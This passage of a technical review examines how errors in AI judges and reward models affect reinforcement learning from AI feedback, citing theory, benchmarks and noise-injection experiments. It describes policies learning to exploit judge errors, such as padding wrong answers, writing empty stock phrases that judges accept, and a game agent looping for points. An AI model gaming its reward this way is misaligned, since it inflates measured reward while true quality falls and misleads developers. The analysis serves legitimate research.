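GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR. What remains is the true signal multiplied by

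$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR},$$

a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. It is the gap between the pass rate of right answers and the pass rate of wrong ones. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, it reduces to $1-2\varepsilon$.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports one language-model judge with false positive and false negative rates of 33.6% and 16.2% on competition maths problems. Right answers pass 83.8% of the time and wrong ones 33.6%, so $J$ is 0.50 and the average reward gap between them is half what a perfect judge would give.

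A more accurate judge can be less useful for training. Suppose the policy gets 10% of its answers right. The judge is then 68% accurate, and 78% of the answers it passes are wrong. It still pushes the policy in the right direction, because a right answer is two and a half times as likely to pass as a wrong one. A judge that failed every answer would be 90% accurate, but its $J$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it.

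GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Noise makes those rewards vary more, so the division shrinks the signal further. When half the answers are right, the policy learns about half as fast from this judge as from a perfect one. When 10% are right, it learns 3.2 times more slowly with very large groups and about 2.5 times more slowly with groups of eight.

### Random errors over a whole training run

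Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the effect of $J$ through GRPO training. Theirs is a mean-field analysis, which replaces the chance make-up of each group with its average effect and assumes small steps. In the simplest version, the policy gives either a good or a bad answer to a prompt, and $b$ is the probability of a bad one. That probability changes as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2,$$

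where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The ratio $J/s(b)$ is the average difference in advantage between good and bad answers. One factor of $b(1-b)$ appears because the policy has to produce both kinds of answer to learn from the contrast, and the other because a probability near 0 or 1 responds little to a change in the underlying parameter.

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, bad answers die out and noise affects only the speed of training, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". At zero the policy drifts, and below zero the good answers die out. By the paper's estimate, $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps. Noise can slow training more towards the end, because the share of bad answers falls as $1/t^2$ if the judge never rejects a right answer but only as $1/t$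 if it sometimes does. Removing 99% of the remaining errors takes about 10 times as much training in the first case and 100 times in the second.

The equation also implies that which type of error is worse depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose two judges both have $J = 0.3$, but one makes only false positives and the other only false negatives. If 10% of the policy's answers are right, the policy learns 2.6 times as fast from the judge that makes false negatives. If 90% are right, the ratio is reversed. (In groups of eight the ratio is only about 1.3, since many groups have no contrast.) This may help explain why experiments disagree. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful on programming problems, where their policy initially solved 13%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful on grade-school maths, where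 a policy is likely to start from a higher success rate.

A KL penalty changes where the policy ends up as well as how fast it gets there, because the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward. For any penalty above zero, there is exactly one such point. If $J$ is positive, the policy ends up better than it started but never perfect, and if $J$ is negative, it ends up worse but does not collapse completely. The exact point depends on the judge. Suppose the policy starts with half its answers right and $\eta$ is ten times the strength of the penalty. In the equation, the policy then settles at 7% bad answers with a perfect judge and 17% with the judge from the survey, however long training lasts.

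### Two labellers with 80% accuracy

The analysis so far assumes that every bad answer is equally likely to fool the judge. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a policy writes good answers 50% of the time, plain bad answers 40% of the time, and bad answers padded with filler 10% of the time. Among pairs with one good and one bad answer, the bad answer is plain in 80% and padded in 20%.

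The first labeller picks the wrong answer in a random 20% of these pairs. The second is right whenever both answers are plain and wrong whenever one is padded. Both are 80% accurate.

With the first labeller, good answers beat each kind of bad answer 80% of the time, so they score 1.39 higher than either kind. With the second, padded answers always beat good ones, and good ones always beat plain bad ones. Its hard labels never conflict, so the score gaps would keep growing as the reward model trains. Suppose this training stops when each gap reaches 4.6, or odds of 99 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policies are as follows.

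| Type of answer | Starting policy | Trained on random errors | Trained on errors about padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| Bad, plain | 40% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Bad, padded | 10% | 4% | 95% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the first policy would almost always give good answers and the second would almost always give padded ones. More labels would help only the first labeller. The second labeller's accuracy also falls sharply during training, because once padded answers are common, it mislabels nearly every pair in which one answer is better.

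If the second labeller gave each of its picks a probability of 0.8, its ECE on the original pairs would be zero, but the policy would still learn to pad. At $\beta = 1$, the share of good answers would stay at 50% while the share of padded answers rose from 10% to 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, almost all answers would be padded.

### How optimization finds overestimates

The second labeller's mistakes covered only a fifth of the pairs, but training steered the policy straight to them. To see why, write the measured reward as $\hat r = r + e$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. The formula for the optimal policy then has a separate factor for each:

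$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,e(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore favors responses whose scores are too high in the same way that it favors good responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, scoring a response 0.5 too high multiplies its odds by about 150, and scoring it 0.5 too low divides them by the same number. As a result, the scoring errors on responses the policy produces are mostly overestimates.

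The average error rises during training even if it is zero at the start. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and independent of quality, their average over the trained policy's responses is $s^2/\beta$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average rises from zero to 2.5. A developer watching the measured reward would mistake that increase for progress.

Whether the policy can exploit random labelling errors depends on the pipeline. If a judge scores the policy's responses directly and makes a fresh random error on every call, there is no consistent error to exploit. A reward model, however, learns from a fixed set of labels. In a small dataset, random errors can happen to favour some phrasing, and the reward model then gives that phrasing too high a score every time the policy uses it.

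### Small average errors and large losses

A policy trained on a reward with a small average error can still have large regret, which is the gap between its true reward and the best achievable true reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves among states, each with a true reward and an observed one that may differ. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. The paper proves that when $n$ states are at risk of corruption and only two are actually corrupt, the agent's long-run regret per step can reach $1 - 1/n$, where 1 is the highest reward. In the construction behind the proof, the two corrupt states are a nearly worthless one that looks best and the best one, which looks worst. With 100 states, 98 of the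 rewards are exact and the average error is below 0.02, but the agent loses 99% of the reward it could have had. An agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt and tries to allow for it does no better, because it cannot tell from its observations which ones they are.

The same thing can happen to a language model. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but another kind of answer is worth 0 and scores 2. If the starting policy writes that kind once in 10,000 times, the average error over its answers is only 0.0002. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes it 69% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, it does so less than 0.03% of the time, so a strong penalty protects against this error, but it also limits genuine improvement.

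If no score is off by more than $\delta$, choosing the response with the highest measured reward loses at most $2\delta$ of true reward, because the chosen response can be overrated by at most $\delta$ and the best one underrated by at most $\delta$. Everitt and colleagues considered an assumption of this kind and rejected it because all of their examples violate it. A labeller's accuracy on a test set doesn't establish such a bound, because accuracy is an average and individual scores can still be far off.

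Another line of theory concerns when a measured reward is safe to optimise at all. A measured reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it but lowers the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues from 2022. If the policy can vary continuously, a measured reward is unhackable only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true one, but if there are only finitely many policies to choose from, there is nearly always an unhackable reward that is neither. A language model's policy varies continuously, so an imperfect labeller can't be safe over every policy the model might reach, and any protection comes from limiting how far training goes.

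Limited training protects against some errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect a training run of fixed length. This is compatible with the 1-in-10,000 example, which describes the optimum. A short run may never reach that optimum, because a response influences training in proportion to its current probability. But the theorem covers only responses whose starting probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, so errors that are harmless in a short run may be harmful in a long one.

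Shang and colleagues also show that an error can help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and all others had −1. Training on these correct rewards moved the policy to the mediocre response, where it stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy went directly to the best one. For the same reason, a moderate score for a common bad response can hold the policy back even if the best response scores higher. The researchers also built an accuracy measure that ignores errors their theory treats as harmless. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

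### Accurate rewards that barely vary

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still teach slowly. Accuracy counts only the order of the scores, whereas the policy's updates depend on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that the current policy writes to a prompt:

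$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

If the policy's usual responses all score about the same, the objective is nearly flat and its gradient nearly zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Reducing the variance to a hundredth makes this minimum time almost five times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided that the inaccurate model scores one excellent response much higher than the rest.

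They tested this by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the rewards they trained on kept the true reward's ranking of responses but shrank the differences between them, so its accuracy was 100% and its variance was 0.11. A reward model with an accuracy of 66% on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.63 and raised the true reward much faster. Across all the rewards they tried, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because they included the reward with shrunken differences. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

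Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly identical scores to another's, so the best reward model for training one policy may work poorly for another.

This conflicts somewhat with calibration, because a labeller that is unsure about most pairs should give them small score gaps. If all the gaps shrink in proportion, a smaller $\beta$ and a larger learning rate can compensate, as can GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but rescaling cannot separate responses that the labeller scored equally.

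### Where the assumptions fail

The reassuring results about random errors assume that the errors are independent of each other and of everything except true quality. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which uses the same model of errors to correct the training signal, states that it assumes each answer is either right or wrong, errors depend only on which it is, and $J$ is above zero. It then estimates a single pair of error rates for all prompts. But real judges share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes, so adding verdicts reduces error far more slowly than $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ would suggest.

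$J$ also changes during training. The mean-field equation allows for this because it describes the direction of learning at each moment, but a value of $J$ measured before training is then a poor guide to its value at the end of the run. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without an answer key correctly failed 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. For the stronger model, any false-negative rate above 17% makes $J$ negative. They compared different models rather than following one policy through training.

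The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score. When people weigh qualities differently, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent that cycle, so some of the reward model's error would remain even with perfect labels.

The claim that noise affects only the rate of learning depends on unlimited training and no KL penalty. Developers usually have a fixed training budget, so slower learning means a worse final policy. Rad and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and make no claim about where longer runs would have ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that sampling more responses per prompt did not close the accuracy gap caused by noise, and that the returns diminished sharply.

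The largest hole concerns exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that the mean-field analysis has no counterpart for errors that depend on the response and that the policy can learn to trigger under group-relative training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, fill part of it. They divide responses into right ones ($G$), wrong ones that the judge passes ($H$) and ones that it fails ($N$). If $a$ is the pass rate and $h$ is the share of passed responses that are wrong, then

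$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h} = a(1-a)\Big[(g_H-g_G)\cdot(g_G-g_N) + h\,\|g_H-g_G\|^2\Big].$$

Each $g$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes its group more probable. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so false positives that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive if whatever makes right answers more likely than failed ones, which might be a confident tone, makes false positives even more likely. If the first term is negative, right answers may become more common relative to false positives.

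In Moya and colleagues' simulations, the policy improved when 10% of the responses the judge passed were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then got worse, and at 50% it got worse from the beginning. The measured reward rose in all three cases. Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training log. The judge's rewards don't depend on which passed responses are right, so the log has the same distribution whether or not some of them are wrong.

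Their analysis assumes a fixed judge with no false negatives and plain gradient ascent, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, if only one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.6, compared with 1.0 for each passing response when four pass. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone exploit most strongly on the hardest prompts, where the group contains no correct answer that would also pass and lower the exploit's advantage.

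## How accurate and calibrated AI labellers are on fixed data

How much harm a labeller does depends on which errors it makes, and theory alone cannot determine that. Researchers usually test a labeller by running it on response pairs whose better response is already known, from human annotators or an answer key, and counting how often it picks the right one. If the labeller also gives probabilities, the same pairs can be used to measure its calibration. These tests take little compute because they don't require training a policy, and almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from them.

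### Agreement with human annotators

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on pairs of Reddit summaries. The largest agreed with the human annotator on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Human annotators agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, so the largest model looks about as good as a person.

That comparison favours the model, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the annotator had been highly confident, whereas the 73% to 77% estimate covers the whole dataset. People presumably agree more often on the clear cases.

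A labeller can agree with a single annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, so human agreement isn't a ceiling either. Suppose that in every pair, a share $q$ of annotators prefers the more popular summary. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If that is 75%, $q$ is 85%, and a labeller that always picks the popular summary agrees with a single annotator 85% of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 75% of the time, but no labeller can score above 75%. The best possible score is therefore between 75% and 85%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. In Lee and colleagues' own results, a small reward model trained on human labels matched 79.3% of held-out ones, so the ceiling there must be at least that high. It is probably higher still on the easier pairs in the labelling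 test, so 78% may leave considerable room for improvement.

Some of the accuracy gap between the three models comes from position bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest model chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In these pairs, the largest model chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. When the two orders are averaged, the more confident answer decides such a pair. If that answer is right half the time, the three models were right on about 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs, so the smallest model was almost as accurate as the middle one when position did not decide its answer.

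Agreement also depended on the prompt. Asking for a rationale before the verdict raised agreement on summaries, but adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. On conversations, the best prompts reached only 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

PaLM 2 is now an old model, and newer benchmarks depend less on subjective preference. According to *FastGuide* (2026), JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same model, and RM-Bench pairs a good response with one that contains a small but decisive flaw. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses new prompts collected from people and covers factuality, mathematics, safety and precise instruction following, among other things. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

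In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested three kinds of judge on all three benchmarks. Two use the same 27-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The token-probability judge takes its verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, much as Lee and colleagues did with "1" and "2". The decision model uses a separately trained output layer instead. The third judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million preference pairs. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the decision model, so they have a stake in the results.

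| Benchmark | Token-probability judge | Decision model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 70.8% | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| RM-Bench | 84.8% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.7% | 85.2% | 89.4% |

The reward model is less than a third of the size of the decision model, but it scores higher on the two benchmarks that most resemble its training data. The decision model scores higher on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The ranking of labellers therefore depends on the benchmark, so a developer has to test them on the kind of judgement they will make in training.

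All three judges are small by late-2026 standards, and the largest models would probably do better. But strong general models are not always strong judges. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which tests judgements of mixed text and images, top judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, were 66% to 75% accurate, while humans were over 90% accurate.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. RewardBench 2 normally asks for the best of four responses, but *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each question into three pairs. A judge with an independent 90% chance of getting each pair right would pick the best of four only 73% of the time. On JudgeBench, *Judging the Justification* (2026) counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always chose the first response would score 50% under the ordinary rule and zero under this one. *A Sovereign,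 Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that RM-Bench scores for judges that compare two responses are not directly comparable with scores for reward models, which rate one response at a time.

Rubric judges, which are now common in training, also make errors. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge, measured against a panel of frontier models, had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85%, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets and its accuracy on those the answer fails.

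### How well stated probabilities match results

Bai and colleagues published an early calibration plot for an RLAIF labeller in 2022. They compared their 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities with how often it was right on comparisons they had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They described the result as "reasonably well-calibrated" and gave no ECE. The test had at most 438 comparisons. With ten equal groups of about 44, the share of correct verdicts in each can easily be off by 7 points by chance, so a plot like this can rule out only large calibration errors.

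The labeller in that plot answered immediately. When Bai and colleagues had a model reason in writing first, its accuracy rose, but its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 and were no longer well calibrated. The model usually named a winner in its reasoning before it reached the answer token, so the token's probability depended on how clearly the reasoning stated its conclusion and hardly at all on whether that conclusion was right. To get a usable probability, a developer has to sample the reasoning several times and average the verdicts. This matters more than it did in 2022 because many of the strongest judges now write long critiques.

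Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the most detailed recent figures. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct, for 1,024 answers in each of five subjects. The table shows the ECE before and after Platt scaling, the two-parameter correction, which they fitted on the mathematics answers alone.

| Subject | Share of answers that were right | Token-probability judge, before | After | Decision model, before | After |
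|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| General academic knowledge | 48% | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| Following instructions | 50% | 0.199 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Graduate-level science | 39% | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.088 |
| Programming | 60% | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

Before correction, the token-probability judge was slightly better calibrated than the decision model on general knowledge and graduate science. Correction worsened the judge's calibration in every subject except the one used for fitting, and its ECE on instruction-following rose to 0.300. The decision model's calibration improved in every subject, which is the better evidence for FuturixAI's design. With an ordinary judge, a correction fitted on one subject can worsen calibration in another.

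Even the decision model was badly overconfident in two subjects. Of the answers it scored above 0.9, only 74% were right in programming and 76% in graduate science, though the science figure covers just 49 answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suspect that the judge lacks the information it needs. A model that reads a program without running it can miss the rare input that makes the program fail, and a model of this size may lack the knowledge to judge the science questions. Refitting the correction on 100 programming answers lowered the ECE in programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

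The reward model looks far worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.455. Passing its raw score through $\sigma$ gives a probability of 0.90 where the true rate is 0.47. These two figures seem to describe the whole test set, since the average share of right answers across the five subjects is also 0.47. The mismatch arises because the training loss depends only on differences between scores, so a single score is not a probability. Correcting the scores with 100 labelled answers lowers the ECE to 0.073. Even so, the reward model classified only 66.8% of answers in the five subjects correctly, compared with 65.8% for the token-probability judge and 73.5% for the decision model.

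Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), who are outside FuturixAI, also found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the confidence of current judges "significantly overstates actual correctness". There is therefore fairly good support for the claim that judges tend to be overconfident, but the table's figures for how overconfident they are come from one small team and two judges built on a single model.

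### Where the errors fall

Labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B label pairs from the summary dataset that Lee and colleagues used, and found that it was less accurate on pairs with lower annotator confidence scores. However, Lin and colleagues treat high scores on the 1-to-9 scale as confident, while Lee and colleagues treat scores at both ends as confident.

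Other data show the same pattern more clearly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related. The majority verdict was right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed and 63.1% of the time when they did not. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

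In RLAIF both responses usually come from the same policy, so they are often similar, and a benchmark whose pairs differ more clearly will overstate a labeller's accuracy. How much harm the labeller's errors on similar pairs do depends on the task. Preferring the slightly worse of two nearly equal summaries does little harm, but on a hard mathematics problem, one of two similar answers can be right and the other wrong.

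AI labellers still show position bias. Agnihotri and Kapoor's token-probability judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on the five-subject test and 8.8 points on RM-Bench without averaging over both orders of the options. The decision model lost at most 0.8 points. All nine of Kohli's judges favoured the response labelled A, even though the prompt included a warning against such bias.

RM-Bench tests for style bias by presenting each response in three styles, from plain to elaborately formatted, so each pair of good and bad responses can be compared in nine combinations. *RM-OPD* reports accuracy separately for the easy, normal and hard combinations. In the hard ones, the worse response has the fancier style. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard shows how much style sways a judge, which is not visible in a single overall score.

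AI labellers can accept a response for its surface features even when it has no content. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, each response was only a symbol or a stock phrase for opening a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, but a later study found that appending realistic text to wrong answers still produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% in Llama-based judges, and up to 23% in Qwen- and Gemma-based ones. A policy can easily produce such text and so exploit these errors.

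Length bias is harder to assess because human annotators also favour longer answers. People preferred the summaries of Lee and colleagues' RLAIF policy to those of the starting policy 71% of the time, but the RLAIF summaries were 24% longer. Lee and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 59% at equal length. A labeller that favours length will therefore seem more accurate when it is tested against human preferences, which is the usual test. Testing against an answer key can separate length from quality, and a judge tested this way may show no bias towards length. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on hard problems, their decision model tended to give lower scores to the longer wrong answers (correlation −0.48). However, the longer answers may have come from harder problems, where a low score is more likely to be right.

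A judge's preference for its own outputs is even harder to isolate, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. JudgeBench cannot reveal this bias because both answers in a pair come from the same model. RewardBench 2 could even hide it, because according to Kohli, its reference labels for factuality came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. A judge from either family is therefore marked correct for agreeing with models from its own family.

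Kohli therefore used the original RewardBench and found that the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.109 higher when the judges came from the same developer than when they came from different developers. This difference reflects a shared tendency to make the same mistakes rather than favouritism.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

If each judge has its own quirks, averaging several should cancel them out. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, and each answered 1,000 questions in each of three collections about the relations between sentences, as well as 1,000 RewardBench pairs. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

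$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On RewardBench $\bar\phi$ was 0.44, so nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.3 here, so even a hundred such judges would add little.

The majority vote of nine judges on RewardBench was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right 99.5% of the time. On Kohli's main set of 1,000 sentence questions, all nine judges were wrong on 51, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

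Choosing judges from different developers hardly helps. The two judges with the most similar errors on these questions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. Using the best single judge would often work better, but identifying that judge requires reference labels.

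Some of the correlation between the models' errors may come from how the correct answers were set. The correct answer to each sentence question was whatever most of 100 people chose, so if all nine models chose a reasonable minority answer, they all counted as wrong. Human errors also overlap, and Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes, so ambiguity explains only part of the overlap.

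This makes the vote share a poor soft label for RLAIF. A unanimous vote suggests a probability near 1, but 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts on the main set were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

### Wrong reference labels and unseen responses

Measured accuracy also depends on the quality of the reference labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used an automatic tool to look for suspect labels in five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. It flagged 39.0% in HH-RLHF, the human-labelled conversations from Anthropic that Lee and colleagues used, and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, which has AI labels.

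These flags can't all be mistakes. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong at random, no model could match more than 61% of them. Yet Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained on human labels from parts of this dataset, matched 76.0% of held-out labels for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Many flags probably mark differences of taste. The low figure for UltraFeedback may mean only that an AI labeller is consistent, since a tool that looks for labels inconsistent with the rest will miss a bias they all share.

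Even a modest error rate in the reference labels can lower a good labeller's score. With 6% of reference labels wrong at random, a perfect labeller scores 94% and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 90%. If the labeller and the reference make the same mistakes, the score is too high instead. Answer keys also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions.

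The other limitation is that the responses in a fixed test set were written before training. The answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's five-subject test came from four models released in 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and a newer policy makes different mistakes even before training changes it. Fixed tests still have some predictive value. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in best-of-N sampling and in reinforcement learning. But fixed tests can easily miss a rare exploit. If the starting policy writes a kind of response that the judge overrates once in every 10,000 responses, a test on 1,000 of its responses has about a 10% chance of including one. If one appears and the judge wrongly accepts it, measured accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

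## Experiments that add known errors

To measure how a labeller's errors affect a policy, researchers start with correct labels or rewards, corrupt a known share of them, train a policy on the result, and compare it with a policy trained the same way on the correct ones. Tests on fixed data measure only how often the labeller is wrong. Because the researchers keep the correct rewards, they can track the policy's true performance throughout training, which the developer of an ordinary RLAIF system can't do. This method works best on tasks such as arithmetic or programming, where a program can check the answer. Most of these experiments use that program, with errors added, in place of the AI labeller.

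### Flipped preference labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that performance hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the pairs were swapped. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

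Those percentages make the loss look smaller than it was, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A reward model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, which kept 79% of its accuracy. If its clean accuracy was about 70%, it ended at about 55%.

In most of the other cases the ranking of responses stayed largely the same, as the algebra of random flips predicts, but the probabilities that the reward models gave to the preferred response moved towards 0.5 as the share of flipped labels rose. This shift can lower the ECE even though the labels are worse, as it did on UltraFeedback, where the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward model trained without flips had learned from hard labels and was presumably overconfident, and the flips happened to offset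 that.

Shen and colleagues did not train any policies, and a policy can get worse in ways that a reward model's test accuracy doesn't reflect. Smaller gaps between the reward model's scores weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty of fixed strength. Flipped labels that happen to favour a rare phrasing barely change test accuracy but can teach the policy to overuse that phrasing.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, provide some evidence about the first of these effects. They trained a reward model on open-ended questions with human ratings, saved versions that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and trained a policy with each. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4 points, which could easily be chance, but it beat the one trained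 with the 65% version by 25 points. The less accurate versions' scores also varied less (the variances were 0.194, 0.116 and 0.067, from most to least accurate), and Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance. The errors came from training the reward model too little, so they were not random flips either.

To isolate the effect of calibration, an experiment would have to distort the probabilities in soft labels without changing which response in each pair is preferred. None of the experiments in this section did that.

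### Random errors in the reward

In their better-known experiments on mathematics, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They reversed the rewards for all responses to a random share of the questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Training failed at 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness.

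The policy could make much of that improvement without a reward for correct answers. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded it for using any of 40 stock phrases such as "First, I need to" and never checked its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the policy began to reason at such length that it ran out of space to answer. The run with 40% reversed rewards scored less than two points above that peak, so the benchmark was a weak test of how much reward errors harm the policy.

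The tolerance also depended on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also limited it in the run with no reversals.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single responses to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of error and found the opposite. They trained policies on short Python problems, each with three tests, and flipped 10% of the results in four ways. The table shows the best score on held-out problems, roughly the share of tests passed.

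| Unit of flipping | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All responses to a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all responses to a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Single responses | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

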